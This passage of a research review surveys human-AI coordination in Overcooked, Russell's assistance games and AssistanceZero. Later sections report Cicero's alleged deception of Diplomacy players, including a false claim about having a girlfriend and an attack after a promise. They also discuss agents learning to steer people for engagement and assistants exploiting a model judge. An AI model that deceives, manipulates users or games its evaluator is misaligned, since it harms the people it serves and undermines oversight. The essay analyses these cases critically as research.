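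At the end, participants compared the two agents they had played with. In the table, 0.5 means no preference and 1 means the strongest preference for COLE.

| COLE compared with | Cooperates more fluently | Preferred as a partner | Easier to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Population-based training | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
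| MEP | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The scores are averages of participants' answers on a seven-point scale, although Li and colleagues interpret a score above 0.8 as a probability of over 80% that COLE will do better. If 0 and 1 stand for the ends of that scale, 0.60 corresponds to 4.6, where 4 is neutral. Participants strongly preferred COLE to self-play and mildly preferred it to MEP.

### Do simulated partners rank agents as people do?

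In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ranked five methods on play with people and with three kinds of simulated partner: a cloned human player, agents trained in self-play, and a set the researchers built for testing. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and "Hidden preferences" is the method of Yu and colleagues.

| Kitchen and partner | Hidden preferences | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play |
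|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring, human clone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit, people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit, human clone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
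| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

To measure agreement, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

Self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, so part of each correlation reflects only the easiest judgement, that self-play is the worst method. The last column of the next table therefore gives the correlation for the other four methods alone.

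| Kitchen and partner | Agreement with people, five methods | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring, human clone | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval partners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit, human clone | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 |

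In Counter Circuit, testing with self-play partners ranked the four better methods almost in reverse. The ZSC-Eval partners did best overall, but two kitchens and five methods are weak evidence. Placing self-play last and ordering the other four methods at random would give a rank correlation of 0.90 or more one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders are close enough.

People also ranked COLE fourth in both kitchens, whereas Li and colleagues had found it first in Counter Circuit and second in Coordination Ring. Training differences may explain the disagreement, since Li and colleagues trained MEP with a population of five, while the simulations in *ZSC-Eval* used populations of 12 to 36. Rivalry between groups is an unlikely explanation because the two studies share several authors and a university. Other human tests of the same methods have also disagreed. *Learning to Cooperate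 with Humans using Generative Agents* found that an agent trained with a human clone beat Fictitious Co-Play, the reverse of an earlier result.

### How ZSC-Eval chooses its partners

Wang and colleagues first train many candidate partners, each with its own likes and dislikes. They use the same kind of hidden reward as Yu and colleagues but add the game's reward r:

r_w = r + Σₖ wₖ φₖ

As before, φₖ records an event and wₖ is its weight. Keeping r in the sum discourages sabotage, and limits on the weights rule out bizarre behaviour. For each candidate, the researchers also train a best response that earns only the game's ordinary reward.

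They then select partners that require different best responses. A cook who stands in a corner and one who wanders about near it behave differently, but with either of them the agent has to do all the work. A test with both would count the same skill twice. The researchers describe each best response by a vector θ of how often various events occur, and put the products θᵢ · θⱼ into a matrix K. They look for the set of partners with the largest determinant of K. For two vectors of length 1, this is

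det K = 1 − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

which is 0 if the best responses are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. Half-trained versions of the selected partners are added to cover lower levels of skill.

Finally, ZSC-Eval divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of the best response to that partner. Suppose an agent scores 60 with a slow partner and 120 with a fast one. If the best responses score 80 and 240, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.5, so the agent makes better use of the slow partner, which average scores would not show. With this measure, Wang and colleagues found that current methods do worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones.

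In a football game with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, self-play reached a ratio of 0.20. Six other methods reached 0.66 to 0.81, and most of their confidence intervals overlapped. As in Overcooked, the test clearly separated self-play from the other methods but did not reliably rank them.

The hidden-preference method may have an advantage in ZSC-Eval because it trains with the same general kind of partner that ZSC-Eval uses for testing. The rankings give only slight evidence of this. In Coordination Ring, the method's ranking from the ZSC-Eval partners was one place higher than its ranking from people, and in Counter Circuit the two were the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that designers have to choose the events by hand and may miss some that matter to people.

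### Failures that an average hides

Suppose an agent normally scores 200 but gets stuck and scores nothing in 2% of games. The agent is useless to the people in those games, but its average falls only to 196, a difference that could easily be chance.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers use them to check how code handles particular cases. They wrote tests of whether an Overcooked agent responds reasonably to unusual partner behaviour and game states, then used them to compare three proposals for making agents more robust.

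For example, a unit test could start the game with plates on several counters, the situation in which the 2019 agents got stuck, and check whether the agent still delivers a soup. Such tests can reveal a rare failure without thousands of games, but only if a designer has thought to test for it. They complement tests with people, who will do things that designers did not expect.

### How a human study can mislead

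The result of a test with people also depends on who takes part. More than half of the participants in the COLE study were new to Overcooked, and all came from one university. In the 2021 Hanabi study, experienced players judged the Other-Play agent much more harshly than less experienced players did. Two groups can therefore rank the same agents differently without either result being wrong.

Short sessions favour agents that are easy to get used to. Each participant in the COLE study had one minute with each agent in each kitchen, which was enough to notice that MEP always went the same way but perhaps not enough to benefit from a more flexible partner. Longer sessions can hide an agent's faults, because people may learn to make up for them. Researchers who want to know about first meetings should report the first game separately.

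Practice also affects scores. If people always play Counter Circuit last, as they did in the COLE study, they have already played eight games by then. This makes it hard to compare kitchens, but agents within a kitchen can still be compared fairly if each goes first equally often. Random order achieves this only approximately. Suppose people score 20 points more in their second game in a kitchen, and 19 of 32 happen to play COLE second. Practice alone then gives COLE an average lead of 20 × (19 − 13)/32 = 3.75 points. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the possible orders equally often, which is called counterbalancing.

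Balancing the order in which people play with two agents doesn't remove the habits they carry over from the first to the second. Someone who has just played with an agent that always walks anticlockwise may expect the next one to do the same and collide with it. Playing with a more flexible agent first might cause no such problem with the predictable one. In that case, the order affects the two agents differently, and averaging over both orders doesn't cancel the effect. Comparing only each person's first game avoids this but requires more people.

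### Training in many kitchens instead of with many partners

The studies so far put new people in familiar kitchens. Methods such as Fictitious Co-Play keep the kitchen m fixed and vary the partner π′. Cross-environment cooperation, the method of Jha and colleagues, varies the kitchen and uses only self-play. If S is the team's expected score, the two objectives are

J_partners(π) = E_π′ [ S(π, π′, m) ]

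J_kitchens(π) = E_m [ S(π, π, m) ]

The second objective can help an agent work with new partners even though the agent never meets one during training. Jha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must each occupy a different goal. In a fixed grid, two self-play agents can rely on the rule that red goes up and blue goes down. If the starting positions and goals change every time, that rule fails, and the agents need one that depends on where the other player is going.

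Agents trained on varied grids averaged 0.931 with new partners in the fixed grid, although it was not in their training set. A perfect partner would score 0.955 there. Every step subtracts 1 point, and a step with both goals occupied adds 3. A perfect partner therefore loses 3 points reaching a goal and gains a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191 out of a maximum of 200. Self-play agents trained on the fixed grid did badly with new partners in it. Fictitious Co-Play did better but failed when the layout changed slightly.

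For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving areas at random, and rotates the result. It also ensures that the players can reach everything they need. The researchers trained every method for 3 billion steps, which takes at least five hours at the program's top speed of 10 million steps a minute.

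The researchers left the five standard kitchens out of the training set, but agents trained on varied kitchens still had higher average cross-play scores in those five than agents that had trained in them. In 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero every time. E3T is a self-play method in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions.

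These zeros show that an agent trained in one kitchen learns little about cooking in general. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learns something like "move to the third cell from the left and interact". The comparison doesn't establish that varied kitchens are better than varied partners, because none of the agents trained with both. The generator also uses the same five floor plans for training and testing, so the new kitchens had familiar walls. A kitchen with an entirely different floor plan would be a harder test.

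### What people thought of the agent from many kitchens

Eighty people recruited online played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Each game lasted 200 timesteps and used an agent from a different training run. The order of the methods was random.

With human partners, the agent trained in many kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001) but lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchen. In cross-play with other agents, it had scored higher than E3T. The two tests cover different sets of kitchens, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a designer who relied on the cross-play average would have chosen the agent that scored lower with people.

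People rated the agent trained in many kitchens the most enjoyable, the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and they collided with it least often. They rated a version with another 100 million steps of practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T (p < .01). Jha and colleagues think that getting out of a person's way may lower the score, especially if the person is playing badly. A designer then has to choose between an agent that helps deliver a few more soups and one that people find less frustrating.

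But the extra practice made the agent worse in the 100 new kitchens. Participants also tried some single-kitchen agents in a kitchen those agents had never seen, and rated them the most frustrating of all.

The cross-play advantage of training in many kitchens is uncertain. When *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* repeated the comparison using the published code, Fictitious Co-Play did better in three of the four kitchens shown below.

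| Kitchen | Many kitchens | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 52 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 175 | 166 |
| Cramped Room | 219 | 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 81 | 140 |

The two studies trained Fictitious Co-Play for very different lengths of time, so it is unclear which result is more typical. In either case, the main advantage of training in many kitchens remains that the agent can play in a new one at all.

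### Benchmarks for new kitchens and better partners

Jha and colleagues report that agents in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge did poorly with new partners in unfamiliar kitchens. They also note that the benchmark's generator can produce kitchens where it is impossible to make soup. Agents learn nothing about cooking from such kitchens, so wasted training may partly explain the poor results.

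Other tests also change the kitchen. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents in four of the standard kitchens and tests them in a fifth, Coordination Ring. This is better than testing in a training kitchen, but the result may depend on the peculiarities of that one new kitchen. *MEAL* (2025) is a benchmark for continual learning, in which agents face a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. It uses Overcooked because even a small change of layout can put an agent in very unfamiliar situations.

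OvercookedV2 addresses a different weakness in the original game, where a method can appear to coordinate well merely because it encountered more of the kitchen's possible states in training. For the new version, Gessler and colleagues designed layouts by hand around particular coordination problems. They think that earlier methods tested only in the original game should be re-evaluated. They also warn against relying on OvercookedV2 alone, since researchers had already tailored methods too closely to the card game Hanabi.

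Before the 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), most groups working on Hanabi tested agents with one another or with their own stand-ins for human players. AH2AC2 provides shared simulated players, which make results from different groups easier to compare and follow human conventions more closely than earlier test partners did. But a method can still exploit the ways these players differ from people.

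### The state-blocking study of 2026

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* provides the most thorough recent comparison. Its method trains agents with partners that learn to avoid certain states. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with an agent from each of seven methods in each of the five standard kitchens. The researchers hid the methods' names, counterbalanced the order, and used agents from five training runs per method.

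The state-blocking agent ranked first in both the simulated tests and the test with people. It had the highest score in every kitchen, both with people and with a human clone, and was the best in cross-play in the four kitchens where self-play agents struggle. People collided with it least often per delivery and rated it highest for coordination. The other methods each did well only in particular kitchens.

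The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers tuned the size of the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, but ran the other methods mostly with standard settings. Every agent except the one trained in many kitchens had trained for the kitchen where people played with it, so the study is good evidence about new people but not about new tasks.

### A test that would settle the question

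A decisive study would measure whether a method keeps its lead with new people, in new kitchens, and with both at once. It should include agents trained with varied partners, in varied kitchens, with both, and with neither, as well as agents trained with human data. Adding variants of these would bring the total to about ten methods, enough for a rank correlation of about 0.56 between simulated and human results to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. With five methods, the correlation would have to reach 0.90. Simmons and colleagues plan to compare human rankings directly with cross-play in their lunar-lander game, but with only four methods.

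Each method should supply several agents from separate training runs. If A is the number of agents per method and N is the number of people who play with that method, the standard error of its average score is roughly

SE = √(σ_A²/A + σ_P²/N)

where σ_A is the spread between agents from the same method and σ_P is the spread between people's results. Suppose these are 20 and 40 points and N is 120. With one agent per method, the standard error is 20.3 points, and recruiting more people could hardly reduce it. With ten agents it is 7.3, and a lead of about 20 points, or one soup, would just reach significance.

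Three hundred people could provide those numbers if each played with four of the ten methods. Half should be experienced players and half beginners, recruited in more than one country. All would first practise without an agent until their scores levelled off. The researchers would then balance the order so that every method appeared in each position equally often and followed each of the others equally often.

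Each person would play five one-minute games in a row with an agent in a kitchen where it had trained, and five in a kitchen whose floor plan was new to every agent. Each person would play for 40 minutes in total, slightly more than in the state-blocking study. The first game in each set of five would measure zero-shot coordination, and the last would show how well the pair had adapted. People would rate their partner after each set. Pairs of people should play in the same kitchens for comparison.

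A group that had developed none of the methods should run the study and choose the new kitchens after training had finished. Before recruiting anyone, it should publish how the methods ranked with simulated partners and the smallest lead over self-play it would consider important. A method would count as generalising to people if it beat self-play by at least that much in first games in the new kitchens, with both beginners and experienced players. Comparing the results with the published rankings would show whether cross-play or a human clone could have predicted them.

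## Does this research bring AI that is compatible with people any closer?

This research has brought AI that is compatible with people closer in one respect, since agents can now cope with many human habits that once made them fail. It has done less to help agents learn what people want, because in most games the score defines the goal in advance.

### The argument, premise by premise

Carroll and colleagues start from the view that AI should mostly collaborate with people rather than compete with them. People are neither perfect players nor copies of the agent, so the agent has to model them to work well with them. The argument also depends on games being a reasonable place to learn how to do this.

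Working with people matters for assistants and household robots, but not for all useful AI. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Stuart Russell, author of *Human Compatible*, describes systems that only choose the next step in a mathematical proof, and such systems don't need a model of a teammate.

It is well established that people play imperfectly and differently from agents. Agents built for partners like themselves failed with people in Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy. It is less clear that agents must therefore model people. Fictitious Co-Play agents did well with people after training only with varied programs, so preparing agents for partners unlike themselves can be enough. Whether games are a fair place to learn compatibility with people depends on what that compatibility requires.

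### What Russell means by human-compatible AI

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He accepts this for artificial puzzles and games, but argues that elsewhere people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

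In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sets out three principles for AI that is compatible with people. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A robot that is uncertain how much an action would benefit its owner has a reason to accept correction. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows which case applies and can switch the robot off first, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that was certain would gain nothing by waiting. The benefit also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1.

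### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined a game in which a robot has to help a person without knowing the person's goal. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ are the states, the transition function and the discount factor, as in other games. A_H and A_R are the actions available to the human and the robot, and Θ is the set of possible goals. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal θ from the distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person observes θ. At every step, both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The aim is to find the two policies with the highest

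J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

The robot's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on θ.

If Θ contains only one goal, the agent has nothing to infer, and the game is an ordinary common-payoff game. Standard Overcooked is like this because both cooks know that a soup earns 20 points. Even the agents trained with partners who had hidden preferences earned reward only for the official score.

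A hidden goal also changes how the person should act. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. If the person does this, a robot that expects such behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Recordings of people working alone contain no such teaching, so a human model built from them would not predict it.

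### A helper that has to guess the house

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a much larger assistance game. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The goal could be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and every wrong one loses 1.

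If a block is right with probability p, the average reward for placing it is 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. Most of the early actions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. The best of several modified versions built 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess through self-play. A neural network takes the history of the game and proposes an action, estimates the value of the situation, predicts the person's next action, and gives a probability for every block type at each position. Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead, using the predicted human actions and an average of the reward over possible houses:

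R̂(h, a_H, a_R) = Σ_θ p(θ | h′) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where h is the history and h′ is the history after the two actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

For the simulated person, the researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight human models. The table shows four of them.

| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
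|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with piKL search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models trained only for reward built faster than people and predicted them badly. The clone predicted people best, but its small errors accumulated and slowed it down. Adding piKL, the search method developed for games such as Diplomacy, brought the clone close to people's pace with little loss of accuracy. The researchers used this model to train the assistant they tested with people.

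Sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varied order, alone and with three different helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < .05). On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. If AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

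The study is small, and it makes people's preferences easier to learn than they usually are. The researchers gave every participant a blueprint, so nobody was unsure what they wanted or changed their mind. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. The study also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training assistants to give responses that human raters prefer, because single Minecraft actions are hard to rate.

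### New results in 2026

A helper that interprets people's actions too literally can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and are building one of two shapes. The first shape needs a block at the side next. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

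The person wants the first shape, to which the robot gives a probability of b, and puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that everyone who wants the first shape would do this, as would half of those who want the second. Its belief in the first shape becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, this is still below 1/2, so the robot puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person starts with a block on top, the robot adds the block at the side and again completes the wrong shape.

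Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then put a block on top, since nobody building the first shape would do that. The robot would therefore take a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the first shape. In the class of games they analyse, this lets the robot identify the goal in one step. But a person who wants the second shape and starts at the side out of habit would mislead the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of concern, and reply that their robot still gives people more control over the outcome.

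In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), study how two players can learn an assistance game by playing it repeatedly. Over time, their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best pair of fixed policies. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share if a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is true.

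The guarantee assumes that the person follows an algorithm too, which real people won't do. It also assumes that the person's goals don't depend on earlier rounds, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose help changes what the person wants.

Other work examines when a helper should act. *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that watches someone assemble coloured blocks. The helper saves the person little work if it waits too long to infer the goal, but it may help with the wrong task if it guesses too early. An assistant that can talk can also ask, which Overcooked players cannot do. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to the decision of whether to ask. A language model plays the user, and the assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from it, much as the 2019 Overcooked study used separate clones for training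 and testing.

### From predicting people to steering them

An agent that can predict how people will respond can also choose actions that lead them to respond in ways that increase its reward. It calculates its best response the same way whether that reward is a shared score or the profit of the company that owns it, and a more accurate human model helps in both cases. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes an approach that improved partners' play in Overcooked. With a different reward, the same approach could make their play worse.

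In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that software designed to select social media content that maximises clicks will learn to change people so that their clicks become more predictable. He says only that this may be contributing to polarisation.

A game company could create a similar incentive by rewarding an opponent for every minute a person keeps playing. Suppose a beginner plays for 40 minutes an evening against an opponent that gives her even matches, and for 70 against one that loses narrowly whenever the human model predicts that she is about to stop. Training would favour the second opponent whether she enjoyed the extra half hour or regretted it. The PUBG study suggests that opponents can affect how long people play, but it doesn't show that anyone trained the bots to keep people playing. We also can't tell from playing time alone whether people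 are enjoying the game or playing compulsively.

An assistance game doesn't automatically solve this problem, because the machine learns preferences from behaviour, and the extra half hour looks like evidence that she wanted to play. Similarly, Russell says that a machine that assumed chess players were perfectly rational might conclude from a losing move that the player wanted to lose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the original assistance game assumes the person knows the goal exactly, whereas people are usually not very aware of all their preferences. Russell points to later versions that relax this assumption. He treats changing preferences as an open problem, since a machine might gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

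### Did Cicero deceive its fellow players?

Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game of Diplomacy, used a model of human behaviour to play against people who could be misled. Its developers, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, designed its messages to match its planned moves, so a broken promise should mean that Cicero changed its plan after sending the message.

*AI Deception* (2023) argues that Cicero engaged in premeditated deception, broke agreements and told outright lies. It describes a game in which Cicero made a commitment that it supposedly never intended to keep. In another, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to. In a third, it passed itself off as a human player with a girlfriend.

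The attack on Russia is compatible with an honest promise followed by a change of plan. The girlfriend message was false when Cicero sent it, and matching messages to moves could not have prevented it because it wasn't about moves. Premeditation is harder to establish. Researchers could check for it by comparing a promise with Cicero's plan at the time it made the promise, and a mismatch would support the critics.

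Cicero writes its messages to encourage moves that benefit it, so it would steer people even if it never lied. Diplomacy allows this, and experienced players expect it from one another. An assistant that treated its user this way would be a serious failure.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports another 24 games, in which Cicero was relatively cooperative and won 20. Copies of Cicero filled about 59% of the seats and 69 human participants filled the rest, so Cicero would have won about 14 games even if it had been no better than the humans. People could often tell which players were Cicero, especially if they had played against it before, so some of its influence may fade as people get to know it.

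### What carries over to assistants and robots?

A policy trained to play Overcooked doesn't work outside the game, so only lessons about training can carry over. The best evidence comes from language-model assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another had learned from messages real people sent to chatbots, much as a clone learns from recorded games.

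The assistant trained with the role-playing model improved with that partner but not with people. In a study with 283 participants, it won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is about chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on human data won 58.1%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Self-play agents in Overcooked had also improved with their training partners but not with people.

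The lesson about variety carries over less well to conversation. In Overcooked, varied partners made without human data can prepare an agent for people better than a clone does. Suh and colleagues gave the role-playing model personas, such as an impatient user. In automated comparisons based on real conversations, this raised the assistant's win rate over the original from 55% to 61%, but using the simulator based on human data raised it to 68%. A conversation can go wrong in many more ways than a game with six actions, so a designer is probably more likely to leave out something important. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) notes that role-playing models are too cooperative, whereas people reveal what they want gradually and often behave inconsistently.

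These results matter for the next step that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, which is to turn conversation into an assistance game with a hidden task, a simulated user and a language model that judges whether the assistant completed the task. For the user, they suggest a language model instructed to act like a human, "possibly with additional fine-tuning" on real chats. The experiment by Suh and colleagues had much the same structure, and its result depended on the fine-tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect such a judge to reduce the incentive to deceive, because fooling the simulated user would bring no reward. But the assistant could still learn to exploit the judge. Suh and colleagues used different judges for testing because of this kind of overfitting.

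Ideas have often moved from robotics to game research, since robotics researchers were modelling imperfect people before the Overcooked study. They also face the problem of hidden goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) discusses systems that correct a person's commands to a robot without inferring the task. These systems improve individual movements but don't plan a sequence of subtasks, and they may struggle with unfamiliar ones.

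A helper trained where the stakes are low can also learn the wrong amount of caution. In the Minecraft game, a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, so acting is worthwhile when the helper is more than 50% sure. If a mistake did 99 times as much harm, acting would be worthwhile only when p − 99(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the probability that the action is right. That requires more than 99% certainty. An assistance game can include such harms if the designer knows how large they are, but testing a robot with real people at that level of risk is much harder than testing a builder in Minecraft.

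### How far does the claim hold?

AssistanceZero's design supports the case for game research. Its planning method comes from Go and chess, and its human model uses a search method that researchers had tested in chess, Go and Diplomacy. Researchers could develop these parts cheaply and measure them clearly before any system had to infer what someone was building. Coordination matters too, because even a machine that knew its user's wishes perfectly could keep getting in her way. The experiment with chatbot users suggests that realistic partners are needed outside games as well.

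One can still doubt that this research makes AI compatible with people in Russell's sense. Designers can use a human model for any objective, and Cicero's helped it beat the people it was modelling. AssistanceZero helped one person at a time, with a fixed goal that the researchers had chosen. In a game with one shared score, an agent gets no practice in handling two people who want different things. In his 2024 talk, Russell mentioned progress in Minecraft but said that replacing chatbots with such systems was "still some distance away". The 2026 work on assistance games has mainly added theory and simulations.

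The sceptic has the stronger argument about goals, but researchers could use games to study them too. In the Minecraft game, they could let people design their own houses, change their minds halfway and judge the result a week later. If the houses built with a helper were more ordinary than those people built alone, and their builders liked them less, the helper would have been steering people towards houses that were easy to predict.
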